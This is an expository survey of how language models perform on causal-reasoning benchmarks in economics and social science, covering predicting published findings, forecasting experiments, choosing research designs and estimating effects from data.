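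GPT-4o's average error was more than ten times as large with six guests between cause and effect as with three. The prompt asked for answers that were as concise as possible, which would have hurt models that need to write out their steps. The study was a demonstration on one puzzle, and developers have released much stronger models since. On the project's website, Maasch (2025) describes CCR.GB, a program that generates more such tests at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

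## Predicting the direction of effects in economics and other social sciences

The names of the variables may not be enough to determine the direction of an economic effect. Unlike altitude, which lowers temperature on every mountain, a policy can raise an outcome in one place and lower it in another.

The minimum wage is a standard example of a policy that can raise or lower employment. Suppose a town has only one employer, and each worker produces $15 an hour. The employer can hire ten people at $10 an hour, but would have to offer $11 to attract an eleventh and then pay everyone the same. Hiring the eleventh person would raise the hourly wage bill by $21, from $100 to $121, which is more than the $15 that person produces. If the government sets a minimum wage of $11, the employer has to pay the first ten people $11 anyway. The eleventh now adds only $11 to the bill, so employment rises.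 In another town, where many firms compete for workers and some jobs bring in only $10.50 an hour, the same minimum wage eliminates those jobs.

Many policies also have little or no effect on the outcome that interests a researcher, a possibility that the Tübingen task leaves out.

### Published findings as an answer key

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict the results of published economic research. The researchers started with working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that later appeared in one of five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. GPT-5 mini extracted the causal findings from each paper three times, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least two of these extractions. Three other models then rated the findings, and the researchers dropped the 27% with low ratings, leaving 10,490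 findings from 2,595 papers.

Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting in up to 100 words, and one of four labels: increase, decrease, no statistically significant effect, or mixed. The label follows the paper's preferred analysis. Three economics professors checked 206 findings before the last filtering step and gave 98% of them at least two out of three points for having the right label.

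In the basic task, a model receives everything except the label, which it has to predict. For example, it might have to predict how government spending affected total output in the United States between 1981 and 2008. As in the name-based tests, the model receives no data. It also does not have to propose a way to measure the effect, which other benchmarks require.

Lee and colleagues tested 19 models on 1,807 findings. The newest included GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, 2026) and Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). Developers have since released stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest in economics, at 83.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in finance, at 83.1%. The average across all 19 models was 69% in economics and 67% in finance.

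These scores look less impressive when compared with a program that always answers "increase". The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 57% in economics and 56% in finance, and its F1 scores match that program's. The researchers compare the models with a classifier based only on which words appear, but it scored 47% at best. Because giving the same answer every time does better than that, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the models use shortcuts.

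Much of the models' accuracy comes from the names of the cause and the outcome. In a separate check on 273 findings, the average score was 68.0% without the description of the setting and 73.6% with it. Descriptions three times as long made almost no further difference.

### Findings of no effect

Averaged over all the tasks, the models correctly identified 78% of the increases and 64% of the decreases, but only 19.16% of the findings of no significant effect. When the researchers removed the description of the setting and allowed "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o chose it for only 7% of the economics findings and 9% of the finance findings.

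Some of these errors are hard to avoid because the label depends on a study's precision as well as the size of the effect. Suppose a subsidy raises school attendance by an estimated two percentage points. The label is "increase" if the standard error is 0.5 points, but "no significant effect" if it is 1.5 points. The descriptions cover the time, place, population and policy background, which are poor clues to the standard error.

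A model loses few points on the benchmark for failing to predict null results because, judging by the average scores, only about one answer in ten is "no significant effect" or "mixed". Leading journals may publish fewer null results than researchers find, and null results will probably be much more common among the untested policies a government must choose from.

In a hypothetical example, 30 of 100 proposed policies would raise employment, ten would lower it and 60 would have no effect. A model predicts the right direction for 80% of the policies that have an effect and reverses it for the rest. It correctly identifies 19% of the policies that have no effect, and splits its answers for the others evenly between "increase" and "decrease". The model therefore predicts that about 50 policies would raise employment, but only 24 of those 50 would. The same model could score close to 80% on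 a test with few null results.

### When a related study points the other way

Researchers and officials often want to know whether the result of a study done elsewhere applies to their own case. To test whether a model can predict this, Lee and colleagues matched 415 pairs of findings with similar causes and outcomes, taken from papers where one cites the other. One pair is about how subsidies affect the number of people who take out insurance. The model is given the result of a field experiment in Jiangxi province, China, and has to predict the result for CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange in Massachusetts.

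The two findings have the same label in 291 pairs, so copying the first study's label would score 70.12%. The models averaged 74.75%. In the other 124 pairs, where the labels conflict, they averaged 44.27%. In another version, the researchers replaced the first study's label with each of the three wrong labels in turn, without telling the models.

| Model | All pairs | Conflicting pairs | All pairs, with a false label for the first study |
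|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Copying the label shown | 70.1% | 0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o would have done better overall by copying. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on the conflicting pairs as on the basic task, so not all language models have difficulty with conflicting studies. With the margin of error, its 80.6% has a range of about 73% to 88%.

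A low score on conflicting pairs does not by itself show that a model misuses evidence. The first study gives the right answer 70% of the time, so a sensible forecaster would rely on it to some extent and would do worse whenever it misleads. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the models without the first study:

| | Without the first study | With an unrelated study | With the first study |
|---|---|---|---|
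| Matching pairs | 83.32% | 79.42% | 87.74% |
| Conflicting pairs | 55.81% | 51.83% | 44.27% |

Giving the models the first study raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on the matching pairs and lowered it by 11.5 points on the conflicting ones. Matching pairs are more common, so the two effects almost cancel out, and overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The models relied too heavily on the first study when it was misleading. The conflicting pairs were also much harder even before the models were given the first study.

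Some of the conflicts may not reflect a difference between the two settings. Only 50 of the 124 pairs contain one increase and one decrease. In the rest, at least one label is "no significant effect" or "mixed", so the studies may differ only in precision. However, the first study lowered accuracy even more in the 50 clear reversals, by 17.3 points.

The false labels also showed that a model can explain a finding that never occurred, even when its final answer is correct. In one example, the first study had found that government spending raises output, but the prompt stated the opposite. GPT-5.2 still predicted correctly that spending raised output in the second study, but it attributed the supposed negative result to the first study's assumptions about monetary and fiscal policy.

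In small tests on 100 questions, GPT-5 did better with low reasoning than with minimal reasoning, but increasing it further brought no consistent gain.

Three economists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, each answered ten questions of each kind under the same conditions as the models. On the pairs with correct labels, they scored 70.0%, against an average of 68.9% for the closed models on the same questions. On the conflicting pairs among these, the economists scored 47.2% and the closed models 36.3%. But the economists did worse than the closed models on the basic task in economics (35.6% against 55.8%) and finance (70.0% against 91.7%), and on the pairs with false labels (23.3% against 50.3%). There were too few questions to tell who is better, but the results suggest that a 100-word description often leaves out what an expert would need to know.

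### Whether the models remember the papers

A model could predict a published result by remembering it. Lee and colleagues showed the models 68 items from the basic task and asked them to identify the paper each one came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, journal and at least one author for 78% of them. GPT-5.2 did so for 7% and GPT-4o for 6%.

The models were not clearly more accurate on the papers they could identify. This is weak evidence against memorisation because Gemini 3.1 Pro identified all but 15 of the 68 papers, which leaves too few unidentified papers for a useful comparison. A model may also have memorised a result without being able to identify its source. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the most papers and also had the three highest scores in economics. In finance they came first, second and fourth.

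A better check used 101 pairs in which the second study came out as a working paper after August 2025. The average score was 72.2%, compared with 74.7% on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.6% to 82.2% and GPT-5.2 from 76.9% to 69.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79.3% to 84.2%. Memory may account for part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, but probably not for most of its accuracy. The individual changes are uncertain because the two sets cover different studies and the smaller one has a margin of error of seven or eight points.

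### Political lean in economic predictions

Economists with different political views often expect different effects from the same policy. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used the EconCausal findings to test whether models make more mistakes in one political direction than the other.

They had four models state what a supporter of government intervention would expect from each cause, and what a supporter of free markets would. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%. The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 of the 1,056 findings, the interventionist one in 507 and the free-market one in 371.

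The researchers then gave 20 models the basic EconCausal task. Contested findings were harder than the others, with an average accuracy of 61% against 75% for closed models and 52% against 64% for open ones. Seventeen of the 20 models were also more accurate when the interventionist expectation was correct:

| Model | Interventionist expectation correct | Free-market expectation correct | Gap in percentage points |
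|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 58.0% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | 20.3 |
| Average of 20 models | 70.3% | 59.8% | 10.5 |

The average gap was 20 points for findings about healthcare and 15 for welfare and redistribution, but only one point for trade.

A gap like this can arise without any political preference. The interventionist expectation was correct in 57.7% of the 878 cases. A hypothetical model might reliably answer 30% of each type of case correctly and guess the rest, choosing the interventionist answer in 57.7% of its guesses to match that rate. It would get 70% of the interventionist cases and 60% of the free-market cases right, almost exactly the averages in the table. Most of the average gap could therefore come from models following the balance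 of published results.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of results may contribute to the gap. When they matched the two groups of findings by subject and difficulty, a gap of 9.5 points remained. This rules out differences in subject and difficulty as the explanation, but not the balance of results, because balancing the test questions afterwards does not change how a model guesses.

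The direction of the mistakes is better evidence of a lean. The imaginary model would make as many mistakes in one direction as in the other, but 15 of the 20 real models made more in the interventionist direction. The average excess was small, at 2% of all mistakes for closed models and 7% for open ones. Qwen3-8B had an excess of 17%, and the imaginary model's way of guessing would explain less than half of Qwen3-8B's 20-point gap. The gap was ten points before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so this training may have increased the lean.

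Whatever the cause, someone using GPT-4o to summarise the likely effects of policies would have received wrong answers more often when the free-market expectation was correct. The gap was smaller in the newer models in the study, and slightly reversed in three of them.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Predicting the results of experiments avoids some of the problems with EconCausal, because random assignment removes confounding and researchers can compare the forecast with a measured effect. They can also use experiments whose results were still unpublished when the model's training ended.

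One common method is to simulate the participants. Take an invented experiment on whether a message increases support for a carbon tax:

1. Describe a person to the model, including age, sex, education and political views.
2. Show it the message, or a neutral text for the control group.
3. Ask how this person would rate the tax on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. Repeat this for many different people and average the ratings in each group.
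5. Subtract one average from the other. If the averages are 4.6 with the message and 4.2 without it, the predicted effect is 0.4.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, applied this method to 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as human forecasters' predictions. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90, which is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not just recalling results.

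A correlation shows whether larger predictions go with larger effects, not whether the predictions are the right size. If every prediction were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that in the later version of the study, published in *Nature*, GPT-4 overestimated effects by about a factor of two.

The error matters to anyone who uses the predictions to plan an experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who expects an effect twice its true size will recruit a quarter of the people required. An experiment designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have only about a 29% chance.

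The predictions are more useful for choosing which of several messages to test. Bickley reports that combining them with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, each comparing many interventions, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

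GPT-4 also did well at predicting the results of a single complex experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, report a correlation of 0.89 between its forecasts and the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

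Field experiments are harder to simulate because they take place in everyday life and often measure behavior over months. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had a GPT model choose among three statements about each result instead of simulating the participants. One statement was the real conclusion, such as "receiving housing vouchers reduces quarterly employment rates", another reversed it, and the third usually stated that there was no relationship. The model chose correctly for 78% of 1,261 conclusions from 276 experiments in leading economics journals, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

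When the researchers repeated each question several times, the model was nearly always right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%. A user therefore can't detect most of the errors by asking again and checking whether the answer changes. Mistakes were more common on questions about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with 319 experiments, in which the model did worse on gender and on non-Western countries.

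This test also provides little evidence of how well a model predicts null results. The statement of no relationship is usually a wrong answer, so a model that never chose it would lose almost no accuracy.

### Experiments on simulated people

Some researchers go further and analyse a model's simulated answers as if they came from a real experiment. *Can AI replace human subjects?* used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. But where the original study found no significant effect, GPT-4's answers produced a significant one 71.6% of the time. Only 19% of the confidence intervals from the simulated data contained the original effect size.

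One possible reason for the false positives is that simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. Suppose an experiment has two groups of 200 people whose average ratings differ by 0.15. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is also 0.15, and the result is not significant. If simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05, and the same difference is highly significant.

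Training on real experiments can make simulated answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. On studies the model had not seen, the distribution of its answers was 26% closer to that of real people than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

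A model can produce a realistic distribution of answers and still get the effect wrong. Suppose a message raises the average rating from 4.2 to 4.3. A model that predicts an average of 4.2 both with and without the message is off by at most 0.1 but misses the whole effect. Kolluri and colleagues suggest using such simulations to screen hypotheses before running an experiment. The models in all these forecasting tests date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

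Manning, Zhu and Horton automated the entire process in *Automated Social Science* (2024). Given a social situation, such as an auction, a bail hearing or a job interview, their system works as follows:

1. A language model proposes an outcome and some possible causes, and the system writes them as a causal graph. For an auction, the outcome might be the final price and the causes the most that each bidder is willing to pay.
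2. The system creates simulated people and varies the causes between runs, for example by giving a bidder a limit of $50 in one auction and $100 in another.
3. Language models play the people and talk to one another until the situation ends.
4. The system records the outcomes and estimates the size of each effect with linear equations.

Because the system sets the causes itself, the runs are interventions and have no confounding. Their results can also differ from the model's direct predictions. Manning, Zhu and Horton described the experiments to the model and asked it to predict the estimates. It predicted the direction of the effects well, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times as large as those from the simulations. This average can exaggerate the typical error, since it would be the same if nine predictions were twice as large as the simulated estimates and one was 114 times as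 large.

In the auctions, the simulated prices were close to those predicted by economic theory, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. If the bidders' limits are $100, $80 and $50, that happens at about $80. The model's direct predictions were further from the theory. A simulation can therefore reveal patterns in a model's behaviour that its direct predictions miss. These patterns are causal effects on language models playing bidders, and only an experiment with real bidders can show whether people behave the same way.

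### Using predictions without relying on them

A correct prediction of a published finding does not show that the finding is true, and a model that predicted every published result would also predict the ones that do not hold up. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large replication project covering economics, education, business, sociology and political science, with similar success rates across the fields. A failed replication does not mean that the original direction was wrong, because the effect may be smaller than first reported or absent.

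A forecast also does not help identify a causal effect, because it does not rule out confounding or other explanations for a result. In EconCausal, the economists who designed the original studies handled identification. Predictions can still make a real experiment more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) analyses several ways to do this without replacing the human participants.

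Suppose a researcher runs the carbon tax experiment with 1,000 people and has a model predict the answers of another 50,000 people from the same population. The predicted effect among the 50,000 is 0.40. Among the 1,000 participants, the model predicts an effect of 0.42, but the measured effect is 0.20. The model has overestimated by 0.22, so the researcher subtracts this from 0.40 and gets 0.18. The correction removes the model's systematic error, and the random assignment of the participants still identifies the effect.

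The benefit of this method depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. If predictions and answers correlate at 0.5 within each group, the best version of the method can reduce the variance of the estimate by up to a quarter, about as much as recruiting a third more people would. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is at most 4%.

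## Choosing a research design and estimating an effect

In EconCausal, models only had to predict results that economists had already obtained. A researcher with a new question has to handle identification and estimation, and models can attempt both now that they can run code on a data file.

### Five research designs

In the invented job-training scheme, the real effect was 10 percentage points, but comparing people with and without training gave 28. Applied researchers use five main designs to estimate the real effect when such a comparison is misleading. X again stands for training and Y for a good wage.

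In a *randomised trial*, the agency draws lots for places. Chance then decides who trains, so both groups have the same schooling on average, and the effect is the difference between their average outcomes:

E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]

Here that is 55% − 45%, or 10 points.

Without a lottery, the analyst can *adjust for observed variables*, as in the earlier calculation with schooling. This assumes that among people with the same schooling, nothing else that affects wages also affects who trains. Economists call this conditional exogeneity. The assumption fails if, for example, motivated people are more likely both to train and to earn well, and nobody measured motivation. Each schooling group must also include some people who trained and some who didn't.

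*Difference-in-differences* compares changes over time. Suppose one town trains all its residents and a neighbouring town trains nobody. The share with a good wage rises from 45% to 58% in the first town and from 50% to 53% in the second:

(58 − 45) − (53 − 50) = 10 points

The towns may start at different levels, but the analyst has to assume *parallel trends*, meaning that the first town's share would also have risen by three points without the scheme. A new factory in the first town would break this assumption.

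An *instrumental variable* changes who gets the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose the agency sends a letter, L, to a random half of the population, inviting them to train. Of those who get it, 60% train and 49% earn a good wage. Of the others, 20% train and 45% earn a good wage. The letter therefore raises the share with a good wage by four points, by getting an extra 40% of people to train. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of training:

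Cov(Y, L) / Cov(X, L) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10

The letter must affect wages only through training, so it would be a bad instrument if it also listed job vacancies. It must also not discourage anyone from training. The estimate is a *local average treatment effect*, or LATE, which applies only to people who train because of the letter.

A *regression discontinuity* design uses a cutoff. If the agency admits everyone who scores at least 50 on a test, people who score 49 and 50 should be nearly identical apart from the training. With S as the score, the effect is the jump in the outcome at the cutoff:

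lim<sub>s↓50</sub> E[Y | S = s] − lim<sub>s↑50</sub> E[Y | S = s]

This design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 50, and it estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff. If passing the test makes training more likely but doesn't guarantee it, the design is "fuzzy", and the analyst divides the jump in wages by the jump in the share of people trained, as in an instrumental-variable analysis.

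The data alone cannot confirm these assumptions. To judge them, a researcher needs to know how people came to receive the treatment, and a language model might supply that kind of background knowledge.

### Published studies with their data

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 causal questions about 139 real datasets. Of these questions, 120 come from 73 political science papers and the rest from three textbooks on causal inference. A model receives each question with the data file and a description of the study and its variables.

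The model has to return an estimate, its standard error and a specification of the analysis that names the design, the kind of effect, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and any design-specific details, such as the instrument or the cutoff. The specification counts as correct only if every part agrees with the reference answer. The model may list extra controls, as long as it includes all the necessary ones and none that would bias the estimate, such as a variable that the treatment affects.

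One question, about whether voting is habit-forming, asks how voting in a city election in November 2007 affected the chance of voting in a primary two months later. A mailing campaign had encouraged randomly chosen households to vote in November, so the mailing is an instrument. The instrument is fairly easy to spot because the question asks about people whose turnout changed as a result of the encouragement.

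Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 with reasoning and a tool for running Python code. It chose the right design for 81.0% of the questions but got the full specification right for only 37.9%. The median error of its estimates was 13.5%, and 83.3% of them fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

| Design | Questions | Median error of the estimate | Right design | Full specification right |
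|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 9.7% | 94.0% | 59.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 21.0% | 95.5% | 11.4% |
| Adjustment for observed variables | 40 | 4.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 50.1% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Randomised trial | 1 | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

The errors for instrumental variables are large partly because the method divides one effect by another, which can magnify small mistakes. In the training example, where the letter raised training by 40 points, a one-point error in the letter's measured effect on wages would change the estimate by 2.5 points. If the letter had raised training by only four points, the same error would change the estimate by 25 points. Discontinuity estimates depend on how close to the cutoff people must be to be included, and researchers can reasonably choose different limits.

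An estimate can also fall inside the reference interval and still lead to a different conclusion. In 36 of the 174 questions, GPT-5.3's answer and the reference answer differed on whether the effect was statistically significant. The two effects were significant in opposite directions in only two questions.

### How many of the failures are real mistakes

On 75 questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right design but got another part of the specification wrong. In 28 of these, the design was regression discontinuity and the model labeled the effect a local average treatment effect. The label in the reference answer was *conditional* average treatment effect, meaning the average effect for people at the cutoff.

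Sawarni and colleagues write that the model confused the discontinuity effect with the effect that an instrument identifies. But textbooks often use "local average treatment effect" for discontinuity designs too, because the result applies only near the cutoff. The label doesn't change the estimate or the assumptions behind it.

If those 28 specifications had no other errors, accepting the label would raise the score for regression discontinuity from 11% to 75%, and the overall score from 38% to 54%. These are upper limits, because 45% of all incorrect specifications contained more than one kind of error. In another seven cases, GPT-5.3 omitted "conditional" where the reference answer has "conditional local average treatment effect". These two label differences therefore explain at most 35 of the 75 failures. In at least 40, the model's specification differed from the reference answer in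 some other way.

Another 24 failures come from one study, the Infant Health and Development Program, which measured how specialist home visits affected young children's cognitive development. GPT-5.3 called it a randomised trial every time, but the reference answer is to adjust for 25 background variables, such as birth weight and the mother's education.

The programme was a randomised trial, but researchers who test statistical methods often use an altered version of its data. This version leaves out a non-random part of the treated group so that the two groups are no longer comparable. The benchmark appears to use it, since the number and kind of background variables match.

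Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the questions misled GPT-5.3. The model may also have recognised the programme and recalled how it began. Its answer was wrong for these data, and in at least 16 of the 24 cases it also listed the wrong controls. A careful analyst would have compared the two groups' background variables before treating them as randomised.

But GPT-5.3 made the same mistake in all 24 of these failures, which are the only adjustment questions on which it chose the wrong design. Without them, it chose the right design for 94% of the questions. It got the full specification right for 44%, or up to 63% if the label in the 28 discontinuity cases also counts as correct.

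Some of the remaining errors are more serious. One study examined whether growing up with more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. It used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, because that is close to random. GPT-5.3 proposed adjusting for measured variables instead of using an instrument, so it missed the feature of the study that best supported a causal conclusion.

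Leaving out necessary controls was the most common error, with 42 cases. In a difference-in-differences study of parliamentary gender quotas and health spending, GPT-5.3 listed no controls, while the reference answer has five country characteristics, including level of democracy and trade. Researchers could disagree about whether the trends are parallel without these controls, but the benchmark accepts only one answer.

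At least 79 of the specifications counted as wrong came with an estimate inside the reference interval, so many of the faults made little difference to the result. This is somewhat reassuring about GPT-5.3's calculations, but a user with a new dataset has no reference estimate to check against and has to rely on the specification.

### Choosing a method before seeing any data

In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested models on an earlier stage of research, when someone has a policy to evaluate but has not analysed any data. They extracted the study designs from 744 published policy studies and used the 74 from 2025 as a test set, because models were less likely to have seen these in training.

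The prompt gives the policy's name, aim, place and dates, and describes the available dataset. The model then chooses a method, defines the treatment and control groups, names the variables and predicts the effect. Besides difference-in-differences, instrumental variables and regression discontinuity, it can choose from two other methods:

- *Propensity score matching* pairs treated people with untreated people who were about equally likely to get the treatment, judging by measured variables. It is a form of adjustment.
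- *Synthetic control* compares a treated place with a weighted average of untreated places, chosen to match its past.

Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, marks each answer out of 45 and converts the mark to a scale from 0 to 1. The method, the policy variable and the groups are worth ten points each.

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, had the highest overall score of the 12 models, at 0.578. It chose the published method for 49.3% of the studies. Always answering "difference-in-differences" would be right for 42 of the 74 studies, or 56.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to matching that, with 54.1%. Developers have released much stronger models since.

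The models had some useful knowledge about which method fits a policy. On the 670 older studies, GPT-5.1 chose the right method 52.9% of the time, compared with 36.0% for always answering "difference-in-differences". On the test set, it chose difference-in-differences too rarely, identifying only 24 of the 42 studies that had used it.

The answer key also allows only one method per study, although many policies can be studied with several. If a scheme starts earlier in some provinces than in others, difference-in-differences is a natural choice. But if the early provinces volunteered, a researcher might worry that they were already on a different trend and look for an instrument instead. Shi and colleagues report that the models often confused these two methods for this reason.

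GPT-5.1 had a much higher overall score on the older studies (0.746), which Shi and colleagues attribute to memorisation. Most of the difference came from naming the variables and groups correctly, and accuracy on the method was less than four points higher. A model that had memorised a paper's control variables would probably have memorised its method too, so the older studies may also have been easier for some other reason, such as more informative descriptions.

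### A team of agents that checks its own design

Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a system in which seven copies of a model take different roles:

1. A theorist proposes how the policy might work.
2. A methodologist chooses a method and defines the variables and groups.
3. A data engineer looks for suitable measurements.
4. A simulator writes a program that generates a small artificial dataset.
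5. A programmer runs the proposed analysis on it.
6. A critic looks for errors and failed assumptions, and sends the design back if necessary.
7. A summariser writes up the result.

With GPT-5.1 in every role, the overall score rose from 0.578 to 0.665, but the system used nearly six times as much text as a single answer. Generating six answers and keeping the one with the highest model confidence used about as much text and scored 0.620, so dividing the work among roles probably helped, in addition to the extra computing.

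It is less clear that STRIDES improved the choice of method. In the main results, accuracy in choosing the method rose only from 49.3% to 51.5%, and nearly two thirds of the overall gain came from naming the outcome and the controls more accurately. In a detailed breakdown in the same paper, however, STRIDES chose the right method for 52 of the 74 studies (70.3%). Only the 70.3% figure is higher than the accuracy of always choosing difference-in-differences.

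The artificial data also limit what the critic can find out, because the simulator has instructions to build in an effect that agrees with the theorist's hypothesis. Running the analysis on such data can reveal a programming error or an inconsistent design, but not whether trends were parallel in the real provinces. Shi and colleagues found three cases in which the simulator's data wrongly supported an unsuitable method.

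*Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that tests assumptions on the user's own data. The agent uses a decision tree to choose a method, runs checks, and changes the method if they fail. Its developers evaluated it on *CauSciBench*, a benchmark by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues that covers the whole process from choosing a method and variables to interpreting the result. The benchmark's questions come from published research, textbooks and artificial scenarios.

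### Misleading data

An earlier benchmark, QRData, has 411 questions, 269 of them causal, about 195 data tables from textbooks, papers and websites. Each answer is a number or a multiple-choice option, so a wrong answer does not show whether the design or the calculation was at fault. According to Wu and colleagues in *Causality for Large Language Models*, GPT-4 scored up to 58% and had trouble combining its causal knowledge with the data. *Causal Agent based on Large Language Model* (2024) reports 57.3% for an agent built on another model, GLM-4-Plus, compared with 27.2% for random guessing.

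In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 75 datasets for 15 kinds of well-known statistical trap, such as a confounder that reverses an effect, a collider that creates a false correlation, or a result that does not carry over to another population. The easiest version of each question names the trap or gives other detailed guidance, and the hardest gives no hints.

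Of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, earning 40.7% of the available points when it read the data as text and 43.0% when it could write code. Writing code helped most of the stronger models, and raised GPT-4.1's score from 25.2% to 37.3%. It lowered the scores of some small models, whose programs often failed to run. With code, o4-mini scored 56.7% on the easiest questions and 32.8% on the hardest, so part of the model's difficulty was noticing the trap.

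GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of 150, its marks differed from human graders' marks by an average of 11% of the available points. That is a large difference when most models score between 10% and 40%, though Du and colleagues call it close agreement. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues showed that a name can override the data. They generated data on whether a drink improves health, sometimes with a beneficial effect and sometimes with a harmful one, and called the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar:

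| Name | Effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini followed the name every time, and Claude gave the same answer whatever the name or the data, so all three were right in two of the four cases. Expecting a drink called UltraSugar to be unhealthy is reasonable before looking at any data, and using names this way helped GPT-4 on the Tübingen pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini were wrong to keep relying on the name when the data contradicted it.

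Models can also propose a cause for a difference that may be due to chance. Du and colleagues gave them real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed bias in favour of men. The models either attributed the gap to bias or suggested that women had applied in more competitive fields. A careful analysis supports neither explanation, because women had not applied disproportionately in those fields, and no field had a statistically significant gap after correcting for the number of comparisons.

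### Effects that the data cannot identify

Sometimes the available data cannot determine the effect. *CausalDS* includes questions of this kind and gives credit for declining to answer them. Each one comes with a story about an artificial causal system and a table of data from it. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rates in *CausalDS*.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy could be used as an instrument to estimate the effect of irrigation on erosion for farmers who irrigate because of the subsidy. But the task is to estimate the average effect across all farms, which could be different.

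All the models in the study worked out the causal graph from such stories with almost no mistakes. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be identified when it could not, usually because the story contained an instrument. Even models that answered almost every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The study tested several models from 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

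The models also overstated the precision of their estimates. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses, the interval was in about the right place but too narrow. If a model's standard error is half the correct one, its "95%" intervals will contain the true effect only about two thirds of the time.

GPT-6 Astra had this problem when the data contained a lot of measurement error. On the harder of the two exams, it made the best decisions about what could be identified but came fourth overall because of its intervals. GLM 5.3, an open model, came first.

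### Choosing which experiments to run

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets models collect their own evidence. In the main task, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has fallen, and a model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. It can measure the system as it is, or change any of about 25 controls and observe 400 new cases.

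The variable names are realistic, but the program that generates the systems assigns each control's causal role at random. Background knowledge is therefore a poor guide, and the model has to rely on interventions. To pass, the model must explain the cause correctly and find a repair that restores at least 90% of what the best possible repair would.

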